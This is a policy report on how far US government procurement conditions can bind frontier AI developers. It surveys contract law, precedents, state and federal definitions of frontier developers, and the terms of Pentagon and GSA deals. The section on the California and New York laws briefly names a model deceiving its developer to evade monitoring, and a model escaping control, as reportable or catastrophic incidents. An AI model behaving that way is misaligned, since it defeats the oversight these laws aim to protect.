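# How many frontier AI developers can US government procurement conditions reach?

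## What is a procurement condition, and why use one for AI safety?

A procurement condition is a duty that a company accepts as a term of selling to a government. Some conditions apply to the product, such as a rule that blind employees must be able to use the software an agency buys. Others apply to the seller, such as a rule that it must secure its own computer network. The phrase can also cover the terms on grants and on public computing power, which work in much the same way. The US government is a big enough customer that such terms can change whole industries. Its contracts come to more than $760 billion a year (Schoemaker 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*), and AI accounted for $3.3 billion of the awards in 2022.

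Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are now among the government's suppliers. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under which it may pay each company up to $200 million but has not committed to pay that much. No federal law requires these companies to get a license before they train or release a model. People who want safety rules have therefore asked whether the government could attach them to what it buys, funds or lends. The answer depends on which developers take something from the government and how much of their work the terms would cover.

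### Four kinds of support and their terms

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). A council of officials from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA writes its standard clauses. Agencies add their own supplements, and the contracting officer, who signs for the government, adds any terms the particular purchase needs. OMB also guides contract terms through memoranda. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, summarizes OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI. The memorandum directs agencies to include terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one vendor, but only encourages them to test a system before they buy it.

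In June 2026, the FAR Council issued the first four of twelve proposed rules that will together revise the entire FAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). OMB (2026) reports that the proposals include a review of the rules, with public input, at least every four years, so a safety clause in the FAR would have to survive that review.

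An agency's choice of contract also affects what it can ask for. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI tool for disaster planning under an existing contract because they could not meet their deadlines with a new one. They told GAO they discovered after the purchase that the contract's terms gave them no way to require post-award testing.

An other transaction agreement is a flexible defense agreement, often for prototypes, that sits outside the FAR. The four awards of July 2025 took this form. The two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper", in the words of GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), and government officials decide case by case which terms they need. Such an agreement could hold a very demanding safety duty or none at all, and outsiders may have trouble finding out which. The Pentagon may use one for a prototype only if at least one of these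 conditions holds:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry shares the cost;
- a senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

The "nontraditional" category is broad enough that GAO lists Microsoft in it, with $1.7 billion in such agreements over four years. The Pentagon's commitments through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can order production without a new competition, through either another such agreement or an ordinary contract. It planned to switch to ordinary contracts at that point for ten of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's sample. The switch is a chance to add a safety condition, because the production contract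 can include standard clauses that the prototype agreement lacked.

A grant pays for work that serves a public purpose, and the government receives no product in return. Its terms come first from the statute that created the program, then from federal regulations, then from agency guidance and the grant agreement itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). An agency can already end a grant that no longer serves "the program goals or agency priorities". In May 2026, OMB proposed letting agencies end a grant whenever they find that doing so is in their own interest. Congress has blocked that rule through December 11, 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), so the older terms still apply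 for now.

Public compute is computing power that the government owns, funds or allocates. The best-known channel is INCITE, an Energy Department program that allocates up to 60 percent of the time on the supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Companies may apply, and so may researchers outside the United States. Peer reviewers rank the proposals, and historically only the top quarter to a third of new ones have received time (INCITE, 2024). A company that wants to keep its results proprietary pays the full cost.

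The department and its laboratories write the terms, largely on standard forms. At the department's computing center in Berkeley, a company can get the core articles of NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) changed only if a department contracting officer approves. At Oak Ridge, a project leader from industry who signs OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) promises to stay within the approved scope, obey export controls, file quarterly reports and notify the laboratory of violations. These duties cover the use of the computer, so a duty to test the resulting model would be an addition.

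### What happens on breach

The government's mildest sanction is to stop buying. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination*, an agency can end a contract for a commercial product "for convenience", without alleging any fault. It then pays for the share of the work already done and for charges that the termination caused. If the contractor has broken the terms, the agency can end the contract "for cause", buy a substitute elsewhere and bill the contractor for the extra cost. Unless the fault is late delivery, it must first notify the contractor and give it a chance to fix the problem. eCFR's *§ 200.339 Remedies for noncompliance* similarly lets grant agencies withhold payment, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend or end the award and start proceedings to bar the recipient from future awards. The supercomputing centers can cut off access, and INCITE can also reassign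 computing time from a project that badly underuses its share.

Exclusion from federal contracts is a more serious consequence. Debarment generally keeps a company out of new federal awards for up to three years. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier and its products from certain contracts. It can follow a dispute over contract terms as well as a breach of them. Anthropic received this designation in 2026 after a dispute with the Pentagon and challenged it in court.

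Procurement conditions can also be enforced through the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly obtains federal money through a false statement can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and whistleblowers can sue and keep part of the proceeds. The false statement must be material, meaning that it could affect the government's decision to pay. Agencies can declare in advance that a condition is material to award and payment, as the Energy Department has done for compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). If an agency did the same for a safety commitment, a developer that knowingly misrepresented its compliance could face these damages and penalties as well as losing the contract.

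### The case for using buying power

The main attraction of a procurement condition is that it can build on processes that already exist. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order on advanced AI that lets the director of the National Security Agency designate a model as a "covered frontier model". The order sets up a voluntary process for early government access and expressly creates no licensing regime. Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, argues that the government could still make the process compulsory through its purchasing. Congress could require suppliers to participate. The president could also require it, using OMB memoranda and FAR amendments to put the requirement into contracts. Or a single agency could make participation a condition of eligibility in one solicitation, or give participating bidders a better score. She thinks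 the better score is often the more powerful tool at first, because bidders change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate.

Governments may make little use of procurement conditions even when they are easy to adopt. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) makes much the same case for using them at the state level and calls contract language a "relatively low friction and politically viable tool". But the analysis behind it, which covers thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate and 2.4 percent dealt with fairness or accountability.

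Procurement conditions may also be easier to defend on free speech grounds than a law that forbids developers to publish a model without permission. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Developers could object that such a law restrains speech in advance, although whether a model's trained parameters count as speech is unsettled. The argument for procurement conditions is that an agency choosing what to buy commands nobody, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. This argument is strongest for terms about the product on offer and gets weaker as they spread to the rest of the seller's business, where constitutional limits on conditions apply. Contractors are already litigating over the certifications on diversity programs that the government has demanded since 2025.

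### Three precedents

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act is the clearest example of a purchasing rule that changed a market. It requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress strengthened the section in 1998, the technical standards followed in 2000, and the requirement took effect in June 2001, about three years after Congress acted. Vendors had to document how far their products met the standards, and other large buyers then began to ask for the same documents. According to Tillipman, vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines.

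That last step is the doubtful one for AI. A developer can serve an agency one version of a model and everyone else another, with different filters and instructions, and the extra cost is probably small compared with the cost of training. A buyer can also check accessibility by examining the product, but most agencies have no way to judge whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid.

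The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) deals with that kind of ignorance by checking cloud services centrally. It began in 2011 as OMB policy on how agencies should approve these services. An outside auditor assesses each service against a common security baseline, and the government then decides whether to authorize it. Approval soon became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022. Schoemaker considers this the more promising pattern for AI, because auditing one system is manageable and developers will mostly deliver AI as a product. But because FedRAMP reviews products offered to agencies, a model that the developer never offers to one never comes up for authorization. Cloud companies could also build to FedRAMP's public baseline, whereas the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified.

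The third program, the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), was the hardest to put in place. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. At first, defense suppliers who held such information attested that they were protecting it. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the required controls, including some basic ones, and the Pentagon responded with a plan for outside auditors to inspect suppliers before any award. Industry and some agencies objected. The plan drew 850 public comments, and the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers due for an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Meanwhile, self-attestation remained unreliable. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers in which 70 percent claimed compliance based on their own assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum. The certification clause did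 not begin to appear in contracts until November 2025, fifteen years after the executive order.

Frontier AI has so few developers that the number of audits would not be an obstacle. But CMMC auditors work from a settled list of security controls, and no list with the same standing exists for the safety of frontier models. CMMC also covers only the supplier's systems that handle government information, while FedRAMP covers a single cloud service. And many defense suppliers depend on Pentagon money, so walking away from a contract is harder for them than for a company with millions of commercial subscribers.

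Tillipman concludes from FedRAMP and CMMC that, as a rule, federal risk frameworks start as policy, become requirements and outlast the administrations that create them. But FedRAMP and CMMC are the frameworks that survived. OMB's March 2024 guidance set minimum risk practices for AI and extended them to federal contracts. Schoemaker called it a strong first step, yet a new president had rescinded it by January 2025. A safety condition that rests on an executive memorandum alone could easily be rescinded too.

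### Three tests of reach

Whether a condition reaches a developer depends on whether the developer signs an agreement with the government or is bound indirectly through a customer that does. It also depends on what the duty covers. A product condition covers only the product that the government receives, while a company-wide condition covers everything the company trains, uses or sells.

Northgate, an invented developer, sells a model called Heron to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses it to draft replies to letters. Northgate also has a much stronger model, Osprey, which it has never released. Its engineers use Osprey to write code and run experiments.

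Northgate has signed a contract, so the government can bind it directly. If Northgate had instead licensed Heron to a cloud company that signed the contract, Northgate would owe the government nothing directly. But the contract might contain a flow-down, a clause that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers. Even without one, the cloud company would have a reason to demand promises from Northgate, because a failure in Heron could make the cloud company's certifications to the government false. If Northgate sold Heron only to customers with no federal work, such as some hospitals and banks, procurement conditions would not reach it.

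Suppose the contract requires Northgate to test Heron for dangerous capabilities and report the results. Northgate can comply fully without telling the department anything about Osprey. Like this requirement, the clause that the General Services Administration has applied since October 2026 is attached to purchases of large language models. If the contract instead required Northgate to test every model above a certain level of capability before its own staff could use it, Osprey would be covered, even though the government has not bought it and may not have known it existed. A count of federal contract holders would include Northgate in both cases.

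## Who counts as a frontier developer?

The share of frontier developers that a procurement condition reaches depends on how many there are, and no agreed list exists. A reasonable starting list has sixteen names. Eleven are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are Chinese. Two state laws, a federal executive order and the public rankings all use different criteria, and only a few of the sixteen clearly meet all of them.

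### The thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches counts toward xAI's total.

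New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The thresholds come from an amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original act defined large developers by computing power. The amendment replaced that definition with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

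Neither law names any companies. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* puts the number of companies covered in practice at "a handful". New York must publish a list of the large developers that file its required disclosure statements, which should clarify whether some companies qualify. For now, outsiders have to guess which companies qualify, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

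Some very capable models may fall below the line. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. If Alibaba trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the run took

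6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations,

or less than a third of the threshold. The model would need about 175 trillion tokens to cross it, unless reinforcement learning made up the difference. So revenue is not the only thing that could keep a strong Chinese developer outside these laws.

### What the two laws require

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model proves dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without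 meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. The company must address the risks of that use in its framework and send state officials summaries of its assessments, by default every three months. If Northgate, a hypothetical developer, met the two thresholds, its unreleased model Osprey would be covered even if no agency had bought anything. These duties are therefore a useful benchmark for a company-wide procurement condition.

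Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California requires the report within 15 days of discovering the incident, and New York within 72 hours of when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fines apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York.

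California also bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The New York act has no equivalent protections.

If a duty under SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, the contract prevails. A carelessly written federal procurement condition could therefore displace the state duty it was supposed to reinforce.

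### The classified federal threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. California and New York combine the two approaches. Their laws use a model's computing power to determine which companies are covered, but most of the duties then apply to the company as a whole. The June 2026 executive order applies to individual models.

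*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) uses a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities to determine which models are "covered frontier models." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates these models after consulting other officials. A model that excels at biology but is mediocre at hacking would presumably not qualify. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building meets the threshold, and they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

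Nobody outside this process can work out which companies the definition covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The federal definition does badly on two criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the SB 53 definitions each year: whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it.

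The administration settled the details of the framework with companies in August but had not published them by mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. Her source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That would exclude the leading Chinese models and those of Nvidia and Thinking Machines.

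The signatories to a White House accord give a better idea of which companies the administration has in mind. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight for frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Nvidia signed even though it is mainly a chip maker and its own models, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, are not among the leaders.

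### Rankings by capability

A ranking at least measures what people usually mean by "frontier", and anyone can look it up. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, weighting the four areas equally. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as primarily a test of text in English. The index also cannot rank models that developers keep to themselves, including some of the most capable.

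The ranking of labs changes within weeks. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX's AI division, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Google's best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and people in the industry were asking whether the company could still catch up. By November 18, Google had the third-best model, Gemini 4 Neon, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

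A fixed cutoff score is no steadier. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed six labs with models scoring above 50. By the company's later count, two labs were above 50 in early June and six in mid-July. In September there were two again, according to scores reproduced in the newsletter The Code. The number fell after July because Artificial Analysis revised the index. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 60 in July and 50 on the new version. A contract clause that applied to developers with "a score above 50" would have gone from covering six developers to covering two without any developer doing anything.

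### The corrected list

The starting list should also include the Chinese company Tencent. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* names Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the two highest scorers among large open-weight models. The evidence is mixed, because that page doesn't use Artificial Analysis' main index. On the main index, Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, names Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small as the leaders, without Hy4. But the list already includes DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Tencent's model outscores theirs on one of the two indexes, so leaving Tencent out would be hard to justify.

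Xiaomi is a closer case. Its MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first among open-weight models in April, but by the autumn it was no longer among the leaders, so this report does not count Xiaomi as a frontier developer.

A strict ranking rule would also remove Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence. They are worth keeping because a safety rule has to account for companies that might reach the frontier next. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, well before it has a model to rank. A purchasing rule might miss a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which has no known public model.

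In the table, "likely" under the state laws means the company almost certainly passes both the revenue and computing thresholds. "Possibly" means it passes the revenue threshold but may not pass the computing one, and "unclear" means it is uncertain whether it passes either. The federal order column reflects the reported exclusion of open-weight models. Where a model's release date is less certain, "by" gives a month in which the model was already available.

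| Developer | Country | Leading model | Weights public? | Large developer under SB 53 and RAISE? | Covered by the federal order? | Place in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov. 2026) | No | Likely | Possibly | Top three, Nov. |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra (by Nov. 2026) | No | Likely | Possibly | Top three, Nov. |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Neon (Nov. 2026) | No | Likely | Possibly | Top three, Nov. |
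| SpaceX (xAI) | US | Grok 4.7 (by Dec. 2026) | No | Likely | Possibly | Top seven, Sept. |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.3 (by Sept. 2026) | No | Likely | Possibly | Top seven, Sept. |
| Microsoft | US | MAI family | No | Possibly | Possibly | Lower |
| Amazon | US | Nova family | No | Possibly | Possibly | Lower |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra (by June 2026) | Yes | Possibly | Apparently not | Lower |
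| Thinking Machines Lab | US | Inkling 2 Small (by Nov. 2026) | Yes | Unclear | Apparently not | Lower |
| Reflection AI | US | None among the leaders | Promised | Unclear | Unclear | Lower or unranked |
| Safe Superintelligence | US | None known | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unranked |
| Mistral | France | Mistral family | Some | Unclear | Unclear | Lower |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (by Nov. 2026) | Yes | Unclear | Apparently not | Lower |
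| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 (by Sept. 2026) | Yes | Possibly | Apparently not | Lower |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (by Nov. 2026) | Yes | Unclear | Apparently not | Top seven, Sept. |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (by Sept. 2026) | Yes | Unclear | Apparently not | Top seven, Sept. |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 (by Nov. 2026) | Yes | Possibly | Apparently not | Lower |

### Two denominators

The narrow denominator is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developers of the three highest-ranked models in November 2026. It is useful for asking whether a condition would reach the most capable models on the market today. The broad denominator is all seventeen developers in the table, which is useful for asking whether a serious competitor could emerge outside the government's reach.

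The share of frontier developers that signed the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements varies widely with the definition. All three developers in the narrow group signed one (100 percent), as did four of the seventeen in the broad group (24 percent) and four of the five companies that are likely to be large frontier developers under the state laws (80 percent).

The narrow figure also depends on the date. In September the top three labs were Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta had no such agreement, so the share would have been 67 percent. The broad figure is less sensitive to doubtful cases. Adding Xiaomi, for example, would lower it only from 24 to 22 percent.

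## Which developers hold federal contracts?

Nine of the seventeen developers on the comparison list have publicly announced agreements to supply the federal government, and all nine are American. Some of these agreements commit the Pentagon to pay a fixed sum, while others only set a discount for agencies that decide to order. Some of the deals the Pentagon announced in May 2026 were not yet contracts at the time.

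### The 2025 defense awards

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, made four awards to frontier developers in the summer of 2025. The first, listed in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), was a $200 million "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" with OpenAI Public Sector LLC. Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements of the same form and value on July 14, according to the department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025).

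The stated purpose is for each company to develop prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems, in both warfighting and the department's administrative work. CDAO (2025) also said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question.

The $200 million is a ceiling for each company. At signing, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each, or just under $8 million in all, about 1 percent of the combined $800 million ceiling. Reaching that ceiling would require CDAO to exercise every option in all four agreements, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* cautions that this isn't guaranteed. The official notices do not list the options or their prices. Even the full $200 million would be modest for these companies. OpenAI's annualized revenue, for example,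 was already $10 billion in June 2025.

Public sources also differ on how long the agreements last. The official notices give July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four. But Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and its entry in HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, gives an end date of July 14, 2027 (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*). HigherGov lists the same end date for Google's and xAI's agreements. The Pentagon extended OpenAI's agreement, which originally ended in June 2026, to June 15, 2027. So all four were apparently due to run until the middle of 2027, although the HigherGov entries for Anthropic, Google and xAI date from August 2025 and would not show an early termination.

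HigherGov's more recent entry for OpenAI, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, still listed about $2 million in committed money when it was updated on March 31, 2026. The maximum value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, so the database evidently leaves out options that the Pentagon has not exercised. The update came a month after an amendment extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, but the entry shows no payment for that work.

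These awards are also a small part of what the government buys from AI companies. OpenAI's one-year agreement to train US Cyber Command on an AI platform, signed in October 2025, committed $3.5 million immediately, more than the Pentagon committed to OpenAI when they signed the much better-known $200 million agreement (HigherGov, *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*). Google Cloud announced a $48 million contract to provide cloud services to the Defense Logistics Agency. Elon Musk's companies, which include SpaceX, had won more than $38 billion in federal contracts by July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work by nine AI firms that had received recent CDAO awards or owned a large stake in a recipient, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

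The government could therefore add a safety condition to any of several contracts with the same company, and the 2025 awards may not be the best choice. They are other transaction agreements, so a safety clause added to the FAR would not automatically apply to them. HigherGov also lists them as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards, with no subcontracting plan required. To impose a new duty, the government would have to negotiate an amendment or include the duty in a later production contract.

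If such a duty applies to "the contractor", it might bind only the unit that sells to the government, unless the text extends it to affiliates. Its drafters would therefore also need to check which entity signed each contract. Anthropic PBC signed in its own name, but the other notices name OpenAI Public Sector LLC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is a San Francisco company listed in the July notice where CDAO's announcement lists xAI. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and in August 2026 its Grok models joined a Pentagon portal under another name, Starshield AI.

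### What the released contracts contain

The companies disclosed few terms when they announced the awards. OpenAI said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported much more in September 2026. The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of the four contracts and their amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

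Under all four contracts, the Pentagon and the companies share information. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, comment on its AI strategy, and send engineers and policy experts to crisis simulations.

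One of the companies' duties bears directly on safety. Each agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon understand the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", so this duty already extends past the product that the Pentagon is buying. However, it only requires developers to share their expectations and leaves the assessment to them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this kind of self-reporting is a conflict of interest and that she wants independent assessments instead. In her view, developers' forecasts so far rest on little evidence and favor risks that serve their own interests, such as an AI arms race.

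The Pentagon later added more deliverables to the contracts but redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

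According to OpenAI, its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. These terms limit what the customer may do with the model, whereas a safety condition of the kind discussed here would place duties on the developer, such as testing a model before use or protecting its weights from theft. The published accounts of the contracts describe no such duty apart from the risk exercises.

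Even the released text may not be reliable. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the language. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Outsiders have little chance of checking whether a developer complies with a contract if the government's own lawyer cannot readily identify the text in force.

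### Civilian sales through the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices and terms that other agencies can use. In April 2025 it began the OneGov program to make such deals directly for the whole government. MeriTalk reported that the early deals covered ordinary software from Oracle and Google. The four frontier developers with defense awards joined within two months of one another.

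OpenAI came first, on August 6, 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude and opened the offer to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google's Gemini for Government followed later that month at $0.47 per agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract*. In September, GSA (2025) added xAI's Grok at $0.42 per organization, its lowest price for any of these models.

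Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* lists Meta among the companies that had entered new partnerships to make their products available to agencies, but mentions no price. Meta's product was Llama, a family of open-weight models. Agencies can download and use Llama without buying anything from Meta, so there may be no sale to which a condition could apply. A product condition on Llama would also not cover Muse Spark, Meta's leading model in 2026, which is closed.

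Prices of a dollar or less also weaken the False Claims Act as a remedy. Damages of three times the government's loss would probably be very small on a 42-cent sale, so deterrence would depend mostly on the penalties and the threat of exclusion.

The newest of these deals brings in more money. In September 2026, GSA and OpenAI agreed on terms that run from October 1, 2026 through December 31, 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Agencies get the license, normally $15 per user per month, for free and pay half the standard price for usage, with no minimum commitment. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million people. More than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT.

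The other deals end sooner or have already ended. Grok's runs through March 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, xAI Partner to Bring Grok AI Models to Federal Agencies*. The Washington Examiner reported that Gemini's price would hold through 2026, while Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* gives September 30, 2026 as the last day. No renewal announcement was found. Anthropic's deal is the most doubtful. The Miami Herald reported that the administration told federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using the company's tools. A federal judge overturned that ban in August, but it is unclear whether agencies can order Claude through GSA again.

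Carahsoft, a reseller, takes orders for the Gemini offer. GSA may therefore have an agreement with the developer while an agency orders from another company. In that case, a condition in the agency's order would bind the reseller first, and Google only through a flow-down clause that passes the condition on.

### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". Anthropic is not among them because it had refused to allow classified use without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

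The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon originally announced seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later.

Only three of the eight, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had models near the top of the public rankings in 2026. The Pentagon had already made classified deals with all three, so the May announcement may have added little for them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported deals with OpenAI and xAI soon after they were reached in February, and The Intercept counts Google among the companies that quickly followed.

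The other five have different roles:

- Nvidia mainly sells chips, though it also trains the Nemotron models.
- Reflection is a startup, backed by Nvidia, that plans to release open-weight models. It had not released any by early July 2026.
- Microsoft and Amazon train models of their own, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described their part in these agreements as infrastructure.
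- Oracle supplies cloud computing and databases. It is not on the comparison list because it does not train frontier models.

The eight agreements add Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon to the defense suppliers on the comparison list. None of the four had a model among the leaders in November 2026. The additions matter more for conditions aimed at developers that may reach the frontier later, and for conditions that work through cloud companies.

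The legal status of the Pentagon's AI deals is uncertain. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) described the deals as signed, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that only some of the companies were under contract and others were still finalizing the details. The spokesperson's account is safer to rely on because the Pentagon is a party to the deals. The Pentagon did not identify the companies in each group or disclose what it would pay them.

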